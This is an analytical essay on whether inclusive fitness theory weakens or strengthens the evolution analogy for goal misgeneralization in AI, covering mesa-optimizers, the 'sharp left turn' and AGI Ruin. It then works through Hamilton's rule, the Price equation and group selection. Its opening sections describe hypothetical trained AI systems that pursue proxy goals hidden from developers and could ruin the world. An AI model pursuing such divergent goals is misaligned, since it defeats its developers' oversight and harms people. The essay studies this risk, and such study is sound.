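# Does inclusive fitness weaken or strengthen the evolution argument for goal misgeneralization?

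## The evolution argument and what it means to be misaligned with evolution

The evolution argument in AI safety compares AI training to natural selection. Natural selection shaped humans only by how well they passed on their genes, yet people care about things like good food, love and music, and hardly ever about their genes. If such a long and strict process did not produce creatures that want what it selected for, people who train AI systems cannot count on getting systems that want what the training rewarded.

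The worry arises from how developers build these systems. They choose a score instead of programming in a goal, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the billions of numbers inside the system to improve that score. Developers can observe the resulting behaviour, but they can read only a small part of what the numbers encode, so they cannot look up what the system is trying to bring about.

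Most people who make the evolution argument describe evolution's objective briefly and in different ways. ("Objective" is a figure of speech, since selection has no intentions.) Some define it as having many children. Biologists often use a broader quantity, inclusive fitness, which also counts the children an individual helps its relatives have. Whether using inclusive fitness weakens or strengthens the argument depends on which part of the argument is being considered.

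### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises. Few of its users spell them all out.

1. Over a very long time, natural selection favoured human genes by one standard, genetic fitness.
2. The resulting people do not want genetic fitness. They want things that went along with it where their ancestors lived, such as sex and sweet food.
3. When people became clever enough to remake their surroundings, they used their cleverness to get those things, even at a cost in fitness.
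4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: both keep whatever inner machinery yields good results, and neither checks what the machinery aims at.

The conclusion of the evolution argument is that an AI system trained on one objective may come to pursue another, and that the difference may stay hidden until the system becomes more capable or its circumstances change.

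Three terms recur in this debate. A proxy is something that accompanied the objective in the original environment and that the agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who began saving for security is pursuing a proxy if they still scrimp when rich because they enjoy watching the balance grow. A distribution shift is a change from the conditions of selection or training to new ones, as when a pedestrian raised in Paris crosses a street in London and looks the wrong way. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. For example, a dog given treats for carrying in the morning paper may start carrying in the neighbours' paper too once they subscribe. The dog still fetches as well as ever, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from an ordinary failure of competence.

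### How the wording changed

The comparison with evolution is older than its best-known statements. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes the term "mesa-optimizer" to replace "optimization daemon", which came out of earlier discussions about humans and evolution. In the paper, a base optimizer is a process, such as gradient descent, that searches through possible systems for one that does well by some objective. Sometimes the system it finds also searches, comparing plans or actions by an objective of its own. Such a system is a mesa-optimizer.

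Their machine learning example is an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door is red during training, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from nature. They write that, to a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Plants carry out routines that selection has favoured. Human brains can plan, but they do not plan to increase the frequency of their own alleles (gene variants) in the population. People can therefore do things wholly new to evolution and perform very badly on its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the decision not to have children "a possible example".

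Footnote 8 of "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that the real situation is more complicated and that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". The paper presents evolution as an evocative analogy and, "to some extent, an existence proof". A single case of a selecting process producing planners whose aims differ from what it selected for is enough to prove that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it happens or how far the aims drift.

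By 2022 the comparison had a much larger role. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used it repeatedly in *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He puts it most plainly in point 16, where he writes that training hard on an exact objective does not put that objective inside the system. His evidence is that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", which he calls the only case anyone knows about. In point 15, on timing, he estimates that people began farming roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability, and that farming did not immediately break their alignment with fitness. That alignment broke late, with a burst of technology that included contraception, along with more self-reflection and faster cultural change.

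Points 21 and 22 of the list give a reason to expect this to happen again. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce failed predictions, but it has no such error to correct when a goal yields good behaviour in every situation met so far and bad behaviour elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that many kinds of search will find, while wanting the right things has no comparably simple core.

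Nate Soares, MIRI's president, centred a post published the same year, *A central AI alignment problem*, on this comparison. Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI system's abilities begin to carry over to domains far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. They could not do either for the sake of fitness, since they cannot follow the reasoning. Humans can follow it, but they did not switch to pursuing fitness. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a fitness calculation. In a footnote, Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their appetites with explicit fitness-seeking.

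Yudkowsky and Soares then took the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticize the book, say it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For" (*Resources for Chapter 4*, online). In a companion page, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe squirrels that hoard nuts without knowing about winter, and humans whose taste for sugar once led them to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. Here the objective has become "passing on our genes", which they call single and unified. In a footnote on the same page, they concede that natural selection is "not a particularly simple or unified process", a concession similar to the one in footnote 8 six years earlier.

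### Offspring or inclusive fitness?

These statements define evolution's objective in different ways. *AGI Ruin* uses "inclusive reproductive fitness", "inclusive genetic fitness" and "relative inclusive reproductive fitness", which could be read as one idea. Other sources leave out kin altogether. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, states the premise as evolution favouring organisms that "survive and reproduce". Hanada writes in the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) that evolution "optimized" humans for "leaving more offspring", and gives contraception and the taste for sweet food as evidence that humans now pursue other things.

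Hubinger and colleagues also shift from inclusive fitness to personal fitness, the individual's own reproductive success, within a single passage. They name inclusive genetic fitness as the objective, then illustrate failure with a person who has no children. That person has zero personal fitness, but childlessness does not by itself determine their inclusive fitness.

An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have had without others' help, plus the number of extra offspring it causes its relatives to have, weighted by how closely related they are to it. Suppose a woman has no children but spends years helping her sister, who raises four children instead of the two she would have raised alone. The two extra children count towards the childless woman's inclusive fitness, each at half the weight of a child of her own, because a niece or nephew is half as closely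 related to her. The other two don't count, because her sister would have raised them anyway.

Biologists needed inclusive fitness because personal fitness did not explain why some species contain organisms that do not reproduce, the puzzle that opens Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024). Ants, wasps and bees are the standard examples. *The philosophy of social evolution*, a series on the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis website, explains that altruism in the biological sense is behaviour that lowers an organism's own chances of reproducing and raises another's, regardless of feelings. A sterile worker ant has no offspring, so its personal fitness is zero, but selection still produced such workers through the relatives they help to raise.

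In a later post, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares considers the objection that nobody can say whether evolution "wanted" many descendants or many copies of a genome. He agrees that the question is ultimately nonsense, but replies that this is no comfort, because an AI system might find human wishes just as incoherent and care just as little about them. That seems right as a point about what people want. People who do not want many descendants usually do not want many gene copies either, so the choice of definition hardly matters. It matters a great deal, however, to the claim that people's behaviour does badly by evolution's objective, because assessing that claim requires deciding whether to count descendants or gene copies.

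### Three tests of alignment with evolution

"Misaligned with evolution" can mean at least three things, and the literature seldom says which.

The motive test is about what people want. Soares's thought experiments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* all apply it. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that did more for your fitness. He also asks whether nearly everything you valued about your children would be gone if they moved to silicon and left their genomes behind, and whether you would agree to die so that something could use your atoms to spread your genes. Almost nobody answers as a fitness maximiser would. Soares grants that many people want children and love them dearly. But they would still love their children without the genomes, so it is the children they love.

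The performance test measures how well people's behaviour raises their fitness, whatever they intend. A worker ant passes this test, presumably without wanting fitness. Yudkowsky's remark about farming makes sense only as a claim about performance. If people never wanted fitness, as he says in point 16, then only the match between their behaviour and that objective can have lasted through the coming of agriculture and broken down with contraception.

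The outcome test measures how the species has fared. None of the famous examples is meant to show that humans fail this test, but people use it to reply to the argument. A commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argued that if humans colonise the galaxy, they will have increased their fitness far more than any other animal, and that their intelligence will be the reason. Kraus puts the number of people now alive at 8.3 billion, which is hard to call a failure. However, selection works largely on differences between individuals within a population, and a species can grow while its members repeatedly pass up chances to leave more descendants. The species' success therefore doesn't show that its members are good at increasing their own fitness, let alone that they are motivated to do so.

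The stock examples sort as follows.

| Example | Test it is meant to fail | What changes if help to relatives counts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to swap enjoyment of food or scenery for fitness calculation | Motive | Nothing |
| Contraception | Motive and performance | Motive: nothing. Performance: the count must include any gain to relatives |
| Choosing to have no children | Performance | The verdict depends on how many extra relatives the person's help produced |
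| Sucralose and other calorie-free sweeteners | Motive | Nothing |
| Ice cream, crisps and other junk food | Performance, by way of health | Little, unless poor health also limits help to kin |

Contraception is the most important example in this argument and the hardest to interpret. People's desire for sex without conception is good evidence about their motives, but incomplete evidence about how well they do at inclusive fitness. A couple may use contraception to space births, and so bring more children safely to adulthood, or to have no children at all. We can tell these cases apart only by counting the couple's descendants and the relatives they helped.

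Artificial sweeteners and junk food illustrate different points, though they are often grouped together. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) uses sucralose, which has no energy or nutritional value, to show that selection gave people a liking for the taste of sugar and no direct desire for calories. The example is about what people want, since a diet drink probably doesn't reduce the number of descendants a person has where food is plentiful. Sugar itself is a better candidate for a failure of performance. Hanada says the taste for it now makes people overweight, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that eating only the tastiest foods makes it harder to find a mate and have children.

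The same summary cites the peacock's tail as a trait that seems to run counter to survival. The tail is a poor example of misalignment because evolution's objective is fitness, not survival. A tail that exposes its owner to predators can still increase fitness by attracting enough mates.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who accept the evolution argument draw weaker or stronger conclusions from it. The weak claim is that agents produced by selection need not want what selection favoured. The strong claim is that by default what they want differs disastrously from what selection favoured, so a powerful AI system built by present methods would probably ruin the world for its makers.

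After what he describes as a good deal of pushback, Soares makes a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He hopes it is uncontroversial that people do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it away for other things. He calls it a stronger and more debatable claim that if an AI system valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, a future run by that system would not be particularly good. His reason is that two goals that agree in ordinary circumstances tend to diverge at the extremes, and a very capable optimiser goes to the extremes.

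The motive test is enough to establish the weak claim, which needs only one example, and humans are a clear example of creatures that selection produced but that want things other than fitness. Using inclusive fitness as the measure doesn't change this, because wanting children of one's own plus a weighted share of relatives' extra children is, if anything, stranger than wanting a large family.

The strong claim requires more from the human case, namely a large departure from evolution's objective in what people do or in how things have turned out. The size of that departure depends on how the objective is defined. If people with few or no children make up much of the difference by helping their relatives reproduce, the departure is smaller than the birth rate suggests. If they don't, the evidence for the strong claim stands and is more convincing, because nobody could object that it rests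 on the wrong measure of fitness.

Defenders of the evolution argument have a reply even if humans turn out to fall only slightly short of maximizing inclusive fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares infer disaster from the idea that abilities generalize to new situations more readily than goals do, not from family size. Humans are their one example, and humans are still weak compared with the machines they fear. On that view, we should expect only a modest departure at this early stage. The reply is coherent, but it makes the case depend more on predictions about the extremes and less on what has happened to humans.

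## Theory: what inclusive fitness measures and whether selection maximises it

How far people fall short of evolution's objective depends on how one calculates that objective, and inclusive fitness is easy to miscalculate. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964 to answer the narrow question of when a gene spreads if it makes its bearers help others to their own disadvantage. His answer, now called Hamilton's rule, is that the gene spreads when rb > c. Biologists now often derive the rule from an equation that George Price published in 1970, and the derivation makes clear what r, b and c stand for.

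### From the Price equation to Hamilton's rule

For one variant of one gene in a population, let pᵢ be the proportion of individual i's copies of the gene that are that variant. It is 0 or 1 in an organism with a single copy, and 0, ½ or 1 in humans, who carry two. Let wᵢ be the individual's fitness, meaning its number of offspring (strictly, in a sexual species, its number of successful eggs or sperm). Let p be the average of pᵢ over the population, which is the variant's frequency, and let W be the average fitness.

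Suppose that parents pass the gene on fairly and without mutation. Each parent then contributes to the next generation in proportion to wᵢ, and its contribution has an average gene frequency of pᵢ. The new frequency is therefore the average of wᵢpᵢ divided by W. Subtract the old frequency p, multiply through by W, and the result is

W Δp = (average of wᵢpᵢ) − W p = Cov(w, p)

Here Δp is the change in the variant's frequency over one generation. Cov(w, p) is the covariance of fitness and gene frequency, which is positive when individuals with more of the variant tend to have more offspring. This is the Price equation without the term for mutation and biased inheritance. One can also split the covariance into a part within groups and a part between them.

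So far the equation contains nothing about helping. That comes in once an individual's offspring depend on its partner's genes as well as its own. Let qᵢ be the gene frequency of i's social partner, or the average over several partners. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* writes fitness as a linear regression, a best-fitting straight-line relationship, on both frequencies:

wᵢ = α + β₁pᵢ + β₂qᵢ + eᵢ

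The constant α is baseline fitness. β₁ is the change in an individual's offspring that goes with its own gene when the partner's gene stays the same, and β₂ is the change that goes with the partner's gene when its own stays the same. The remainder eᵢ is whatever the fit leaves unexplained, and the fitting procedure guarantees that it does not covary with p or q. Put this expression into the Price equation. The constant and the remainder drop out, which leaves

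W Δp = β₁ Var(p) + β₂ Cov(p, q)

Var(p), the variance, measures how much individuals differ in the gene. Now take it outside a bracket:

W Δp = (β₁ + rβ₂) Var(p), where r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p)

The variance is positive as long as individuals differ, so the variant spreads exactly when β₁ + rβ₂ is above zero. For a gene that makes its bearers help, β₁ is a loss, −c, and β₂ is a gain, b, so the condition becomes rb > c.

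Relatedness, r, is itself a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that predicts a partner's gene frequency (q) from one's own (p). If q rises by ½ on average when p rises by 1, r is ½. Rubin stresses that relatedness is measured relative to the rest of the population. Two strangers share nearly all their DNA, but r between them is about zero because a stranger is no more likely than anyone else to carry the variant being studied. A full sibling is more likely to carry it because both siblings inherited from the same parents.

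In the regression, b is the benefit an individual receives from its partner, but in Hamilton's rule it is the benefit the individual gives. The two are interchangeable because every benefit received is also a benefit given, so the population totals are the same. Neighbour-modulated fitness counts what an individual receives, while inclusive fitness counts what it causes. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, biologists usually regard the two measures as equivalent, but inclusive fitness has the advantage that an individual can, in principle, control it. This is why people speak of organisms as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness rather than neighbour-modulated fitness.

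### A population of sixteen

In this example, sixteen individuals, each with one copy of the gene, live in eight pairs. Half of them carry a variant that makes them help their partner. Three pairs contain two helpers, three contain two non-helpers, and two contain one of each. Three quarters of helpers therefore have a helping partner, compared with one quarter of non-helpers. The difference, ½, is r. Each individual would have two offspring if it neither gave nor received help, and helping reduces the helper's own offspring by one. The last two columns of the table show what happens when help gives the partner 3 extra offspring and when it gives 1.5.

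| Individual | Partner | Number of such individuals | Offspring each if b = 3 | Offspring each if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Helper | 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Helper | Non-helper | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-helper | Helper | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Non-helper | Non-helper | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With b = 3, rb is 1.5, more than the cost of 1, so the rule predicts that helping will spread. Helpers average 3.25 offspring and non-helpers 2.75, and the helping variant's share rises from 50% to 54% in one generation. With b = 1.5, rb is 0.75, less than the cost. Helpers average 2.125 offspring and non-helpers 2.375, so the helping variant's share falls from 50% to 47%, even though a pair of helpers still has more offspring than a pair of non-helpers.

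### The sterile worker

A termite worker that never breeds is an extreme case of a helper. Suppose it could have raised one offspring on its own, but its labour instead lets a queen related to it by ½ raise three extra offspring. The same calculation gives ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, so a gene that disposes the worker to help spreads even though the worker has no offspring.

A gene for sterility can be inherited if it acts conditionally, as Liao, Rong and Queller explain in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (2015). It leads some of its carriers to give up breeding and help relatives, who carry the same gene more often than chance would predict and pass it on. Rubin shows that the condition makes little difference to the arithmetic. If individuals end up in the worker's position with some fixed probability, multiplying rb − c by that probability doesn't change its sign.

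The worker's lack of offspring is therefore not an evolutionary failure, but her inclusive fitness is still lower than the queen's. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) compares two individuals related by ½, one of whom breeds and has f offspring with the other's help. Breeding is worth f to the breeder, and helping is worth f/2 to the helper, so a worker would gain by swapping places with the queen. In a colony with N workers, the queen's total inclusive fitness is roughly N times a worker's, so in a colony of over a million workers, each has less than about a millionth of the queen's. Workers still do well by evolution's objective if working gives them more inclusive fitness than their other options, which usually don't include becoming queen. A childless aunt's inclusive fitness should likewise be compared with what she could have had by acting differently.

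### How to count

Hamilton's method subtracts the offspring that an individual owes to others' help and adds those it causes among relatives. Suppose Anna has three children but would have had only two without her mother's childcare. Her brother has four, one of whom he could afford only because Anna lent him money. Anna's total is 2½, with two for her own children and ½ for her brother's extra child. Her third child adds ½ to her mother's total, and her brother's other three children add nothing to Anna's.

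A common mistake is to add all of a person's own children to all of their relatives' children, with the relatives' children weighted by relatedness. For Anna that gives 3 + ½ × 4 = 5, twice the correct figure. The error is larger for a man who emigrates, has no children and never helps his three siblings, who have nine children between them. This method gives him 4½, but the correct figure is zero because all nine would have been born even without him.

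Rubin calls the mistaken method the "simple weighted sum" and notes that it is extremely common, especially in research on animal signals. It counts the same birth more than once, which can reverse a prediction. In the example of the sixteen individuals, with help worth 1.5, helpers have on average 0.25 fewer offspring of their own than non-helpers, and that figure already includes the effect of the help they receive. If each helper is also credited with the help it gives, ½ × 1.5 = 0.75, helping appears to be ahead by 0.5 and should spread, but it is in fact dying out. Wild and West make the same point algebraically, following a 1982 paper by the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen. They show that between full siblings, double counting turns the correct condition, b/2 > c, into the much weaker b > c.

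In Wild and West's account, calculating inclusive fitness means removing only the effects of help that departs from what everybody gets. If every child in a population benefits from the same clean water, or every mother from the same amount of grandmothering, that support belongs to the baseline and parents keep the credit. Suppose a species breeds only in pairs, and one partner must help for the other to have two offspring. If one removes every offspring that depended on a helper, the breeder scores zero and the helper scores 2r, which wrongly implies that each should help rather than breed. Wild and West instead ask what happens when an individual helps slightly more than average. It loses offspring at a rate of 2 and gains at a rate of 2r, a net loss unless the partners are clones.

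The biologists Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions took such absurdities as a reason to replace inclusive fitness. Their alternative, "folk inclusive fitness", counts all of an individual's own offspring and adds the weighted effects of its help. They knew about the double counting but argued that it hardly matters for a gene that individuals seldom express, since a helper's relatives will then rarely be helping too. Rubin allows that this may make the measure suitable for studying long-term evolution. Wild and West reply that a gene that is rare in a population can still be common within a family. Fromhage and Jennions also proposed comparing an individual's score with the score it would have had if it alone had acted differently. This comparison removes the error, and Wild and West show in an example that it gives the ordinary inclusive-fitness effect. So in practice both camps would ask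 how many births a person and their relatives would have had if that person had behaved otherwise.

Inclusive fitness can count behaviour as help even when it does not look like help. In one of Wild and West's models, young animals either stay and compete for a place in the group where they were born or leave, with a probability μ of dying on the way. Leaving frees a place that a relative may fill. If nobody else leaves, selection favours leaving whenever relatedness within the group exceeds μ, even though leaving lowers the animal's own prospects.

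### Organisms and genes

Writers on AI alignment usually say "inclusive genetic fitness", which can mean either a property of an organism (the quantity computed in Anna's example) or the success of a gene variant, or allele, meaning the change in its frequency. Hubinger and colleagues move from the first meaning to the second when they point out that people do not plan to make their own alleles more frequent.

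Hamilton's rule connects inclusive fitness to changes in gene frequency: the sign of a behaviour's average inclusive-fitness effect shows whether genes for that behaviour are spreading. But the two are not interchangeable. Every organism in a population can have fewer offspring than it might have had, but the variants of a gene cannot all become rarer, because their frequencies add up to one. If every individual had twice as many offspring, Cov(w, p) and W would both double and Δp would not change. A variant can also spread without benefiting its carriers, for instance by getting into more than half of their eggs or sperm.

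The evidence needed to show that "people are bad at spreading their genes" depends on whether the claim is about organisms or genes. If it is about organisms, the evidence is how many children people have and how much they help relatives, compared with what they could have managed. A claim about genes instead requires evidence of which variants are becoming rarer, and there may be no such variants in a population where everyone has equally small families. The billions of copies of human DNA in existence neither support nor rebut the claim about organisms, because counting them doesn't compare what people did with what they could have managed.

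### Does selection maximise anything?

Hamilton's rule predicts whether a gene will become more or less common. Saying that evolution has an objective implies more, namely that selection increases some quantity and that evolved organisms have a great deal of it. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch notes that such a claim could be about a population's average fitness or individuals' behaviour, and about the equilibrium evolution reaches or the direction of change. Birch concludes that none of these versions has been proven as a general law.

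Average fitness is the easiest candidate to rule out, because selection can lower it. In the earlier example with sixteen individuals and b = 3, pairing them at random makes r zero. If all of them help, each has four offspring. A non-helper that appears among them has five, so its type spreads until nobody helps and everyone has two, which means selection alone has halved average fitness. In this example an individual's fitness depends on what others do, but the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964, with a model in which two genes interact, that average fitness can fall even when individual fitness doesn't depend on others.

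R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection" equates a rate of increase in average fitness with a variance, which cannot be negative. But that rate covers only the part of the change that would occur if each gene's average effect stayed fixed while selection altered the frequencies. Selection often changes those effects too, which Birch's *Fitness maximization* compares to reshaping the landscape while pushing a population uphill. Average fitness can therefore fall even though the theorem is correct.

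The version that matters for the evolution argument is about individuals. Students of animal behaviour routinely assume that animals act as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, and Grafen has tried to justify this assumption mathematically. He proves links between the Price equation and an "optimisation programme" of the sort economists use, which consists of a set of strategies open to an individual and a quantity that a best strategy makes as large as possible. If every individual uses a best available strategy, fitness does not vary between individuals, so there is no selection, and no available strategy would spread if introduced. Conversely, if there is no selection and no available strategy would spread, every individual is using a best strategy. If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with fitness. If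 all do equally badly, there is no selection, but a better strategy would spread if it appeared.

Grafen's 2002 proofs left out social behaviour. In 2006 he extended them to include it, and the extended proofs hold for inclusive fitness. They still assume no mutation, fair inheritance, individuals who all face the same problem, and fitness that does not depend on how common each strategy is. Andy Gardner and John Welch have suggested a way to drop the last assumption by treating everyone else's behaviour as part of an individual's environment. The best strategy then depends on what others are doing at the time.

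Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show what students of behaviour want them to show, which is that populations settle where individuals are doing the best they can. Sickle-cell anaemia is a counterexample. Where malaria is common, one copy of a certain gene variant protects against it, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. The population settles at a stable frequency of the variant, with many people unprotected and some ill. A population can also be at its best and not stay there. If everyone had exactly one copy, all would be protected, but a quarter of their children would inherit two copies and another quarter none. The links also do not show that evolution moves towards the best strategies over time, because they hold equally in populations that cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy gives way to the one that beats it.

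The biologist Peter Hammerstein is more optimistic about the long run. He compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, such as the sickle-cell equilibrium, until new mutations get it moving again. At its final stop, each individual is making its best response to the others. Birch replies that this requires the environment to stay the same for long enough and the genes to be flexible enough, and no theorem can guarantee either. He recommends giving up the search for a universal principle and asking instead under what conditions selection maximises fitness, and which traits evolved under those conditions. Even Hammerstein's theory, the most favourable to maximisation, predicts well-adapted behaviour only in long-lasting conditions. Contraception and mass schooling are very recent, so the theory would lead us to expect a poor fit between modern human behaviour and fitness.

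### Whether individuals have an inclusive fitness at all

A more radical objection is that inclusive fitness is in general undefined for individuals, as the mathematical biologists Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak conclude in their 2016 paper *There Is No Inclusive Fitness at the Level of the Individual*. Calculating Anna's inclusive fitness requires dividing births among the people who caused them, which is possible only if their separate effects add up to the total. If a child is born because a grandmother helped and an uncle gave money, and neither alone would have made any difference, there is no way to determine how much of the birth is due to the uncle.

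Levin and Grafen (2019), who defend inclusive fitness in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, agree that it is undefined to the extent that effects are not additive, but think it is a good enough approximation to keep. The usual justification is weak selection. If each new gene variant alters behaviour only slightly, any effect that requires two individuals to change at once is the product of two small numbers and can be ignored. Wild and West apply this to termites, whose elaborate castes probably evolved through many small steps. Where an effect depends on two parties jointly, Wild and West divide it equally between the two.

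Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset's *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?* (2020) specifies the conditions more exactly. When no mutant can invade a population, some quantity is at a maximum, given what everyone else is doing. In general, that quantity is an average over all the bearers of a gene variant, and it depends partly on events in earlier generations that no individual controls. Each individual can appear to maximise it for itself only when selection is weak. So whether a claim about maximisation holds depends on whether it is about organisms or genes, a distinction alignment writers tend to overlook.

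This dispute became notorious in 2010, when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *The evolution of eusociality*, published in *Nature*. Edward O. Wilson, an authority on ants, had earlier been one of the theory's main proponents. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recounts the response, which included a reply with 137 signatories (Abbot and colleagues, 2011). The two sides seemed to contradict each other flatly. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds", while the 137 signatories wrote that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

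They could both say this because they meant different things by b and c, as van Veelen (2025) explains in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. Suppose that, among the sixteen individuals described earlier, help still gives the partner 1.5 extra offspring and costs the helper 1, but when both partners help, each has a further 0.4. Helping then spreads, since helpers average 2.425 offspring and non-helpers 2.375. Someone who defines b and c by what a lone helper gives and loses gets rb − c = −0.25 and wrongly predicts that helping will decline. Someone who instead obtains b and c by fitting the regression line gets a benefit of 1.7 and a cost of 0.8, and the rule gives the right answer, as it always does when b and c are obtained this way. But these values change with how common helpers are. When helpers are very rare, the same procedure gives about 1.63 and 0.87, and helping declines.

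Van Veelen's solution is to let the rule have as many terms as the situation requires. With one interaction between partners it becomes

r₀,₁b₀,₁ + r₁,₁b₁,₁ > c

The first product is the familiar ½ × 1.5. In the second, b₁,₁ is the bonus of 0.4, and r₁,₁ is the chance that a helper's partner also helps, which equals r + (1 − r)p. When half the population helps, that chance is ¾ and the left side is 1.05, just above the cost of 1. When hardly anyone helps, the chance is about ½, the left side is about 0.95, and helping dies out. The tipping point is where a quarter of the population helps. The benefits and costs now stay constant, and only r₁,₁ changes with the share of helpers.

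Van Veelen's larger point is that all of these rules, including the original one and even a rule with no social term, correctly give the direction of selection. Generality is therefore no reason to prefer one over another. The rules differ in whether their terms describe something real about the behaviour. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) likewise observes that the regression form covers every case of natural selection, including those with r = 0, which leaves what the rule explains open to debate. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on van Veelen's paper, notes that the new version cannot forecast the outcome of selection, because one must supply the outcome to fit the terms.

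On sterile workers, the two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests. In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, Nowak and Allen (2015) still held that inclusive fitness has limited value and accused its defenders of "dubious mathematics". But in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) read them as now saying only that, if relatedness is high and constant, other factors determine which species evolve worker castes. They replied that this follows from Hamilton's rule, because if relatedness (r) is constant, only b and c can make a difference. Neither side doubts that a gene carried by sterile workers can spread through the breeders they help.

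### What misalignment can mean without a universal maximum

If selection does not always maximise anything, then "people are misaligned with evolution" cannot mean that people have fallen from a fitness peak that evolved creatures normally occupy. A population with sickle-cell anaemia is also below its peak, for reasons unrelated to anyone's goals. So the fact that people have fewer descendants than they conceivably could does not by itself show that they are misaligned with evolution.

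The theory does support a more modest standard, comparing what a person did with what they could feasibly have done, given how everyone else was behaving. The better action is the one that leads to more births, counting the person's own in full and weighting those they caused among relatives by relatedness. If a couple could have raised four children, chose to raise one, and gave their relatives no more help as a result, they did worse by evolution's objective than they could have done. No side in the dispute over maximisation has a version of the rule under which the couple did better by raising one child. The difficulty of dividing credit between, say, a grandmother and an uncle applies to births they jointly brought about. It makes any estimate of the value of kin help uncertain, but it doesn't give anyone credit for births that never happened.

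Under this standard, a whole population can also perform badly without selection acting against it. If everyone has a family of the same small size for reasons unrelated to genetic differences, Cov(w, p) is zero and no gene becomes rarer. This is Grafen's case of individuals who all do equally badly. A taste for larger families would spread if it arose and children inherited it. Selection against small families requires that some people already do better than others, so its absence would not show that small families serve fitness.

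The lack of a fixed quantity that selection maximises mainly weakens the evolution argument's rhetoric. Yudkowsky describes evolution as training hard on an exact objective, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe that objective as single and unified. These descriptions suggest that selection raised one fixed score for hundreds of millions of years. Selection actually favoured some variants over others locally, in a direction that could shift as the population changed. This makes evolution a weaker example of a process that optimised a fixed target and still missed. But whether anything was ever at a maximum doesn't matter if the argument needs only that selection shaped creatures that knowingly pass up chances to leave more descendants.

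## Theory: group selection and the success of the species as a whole

Some biologists describe selection as acting on whole groups as well as on individuals and their relatives, and some writers on AI judge evolution's success by the size of the species. Under either view, a person with few children might still serve evolution's objective by helping the group or species flourish.

### Selection between groups and within them

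In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their breeding to keep their group in balance with its resources. John Maynard Smith and George Williams soon attacked the idea, as Krupp (2024) recounts in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*. They argued that an animal that did not limit its breeding would leave more offspring than its neighbours, and its type would take over the group. Critics concluded that group selection needed special conditions, such as small groups that exchange few members and often die out.

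Group selection returned in the 1970s in a mathematical form, which Gardner (2017) calls the levels-of-selection approach. It starts from the Price equation and splits the covariance of fitness and gene frequency in two. For groups of equal size,

W Δp = Cov(W₉, p₉) + average of Cov(w, p) within each group

where W₉ and p₉ are a group's average fitness and average gene frequency. The first term compares groups with one another, and the second compares members of the same group.

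The sixteen individuals from the Hamilton's rule example also illustrate this, with each pair as a group. When help is worth 3 offspring and costs 1, pairs of helpers average 4 offspring per member, mixed pairs 3 and pairs of non-helpers 2. Groups with more helpers average more offspring, so the first term is positive, at 0.375. But within a mixed pair, the helper has 1 offspring and the non-helper 5, so the second term is −0.25. The sum is 0.125, which equals (rb − c) Var(p), and helpers rise from 50% to 54% as before. When help is worth only 1.5 offspring, the terms are 0.094 and −0.156, so helping declines.

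The two methods always agree in this way. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, writes the part between groups as (b − c)R and the part within them as −c(1 − R). Added together, they make bR − c, which is Hamilton's rule. (Here R, b and c take different values from before, because the group average includes the individual itself. In the example they are ¾, 6 and 4, and 6 × ¾ − 4 is the familiar ½.)

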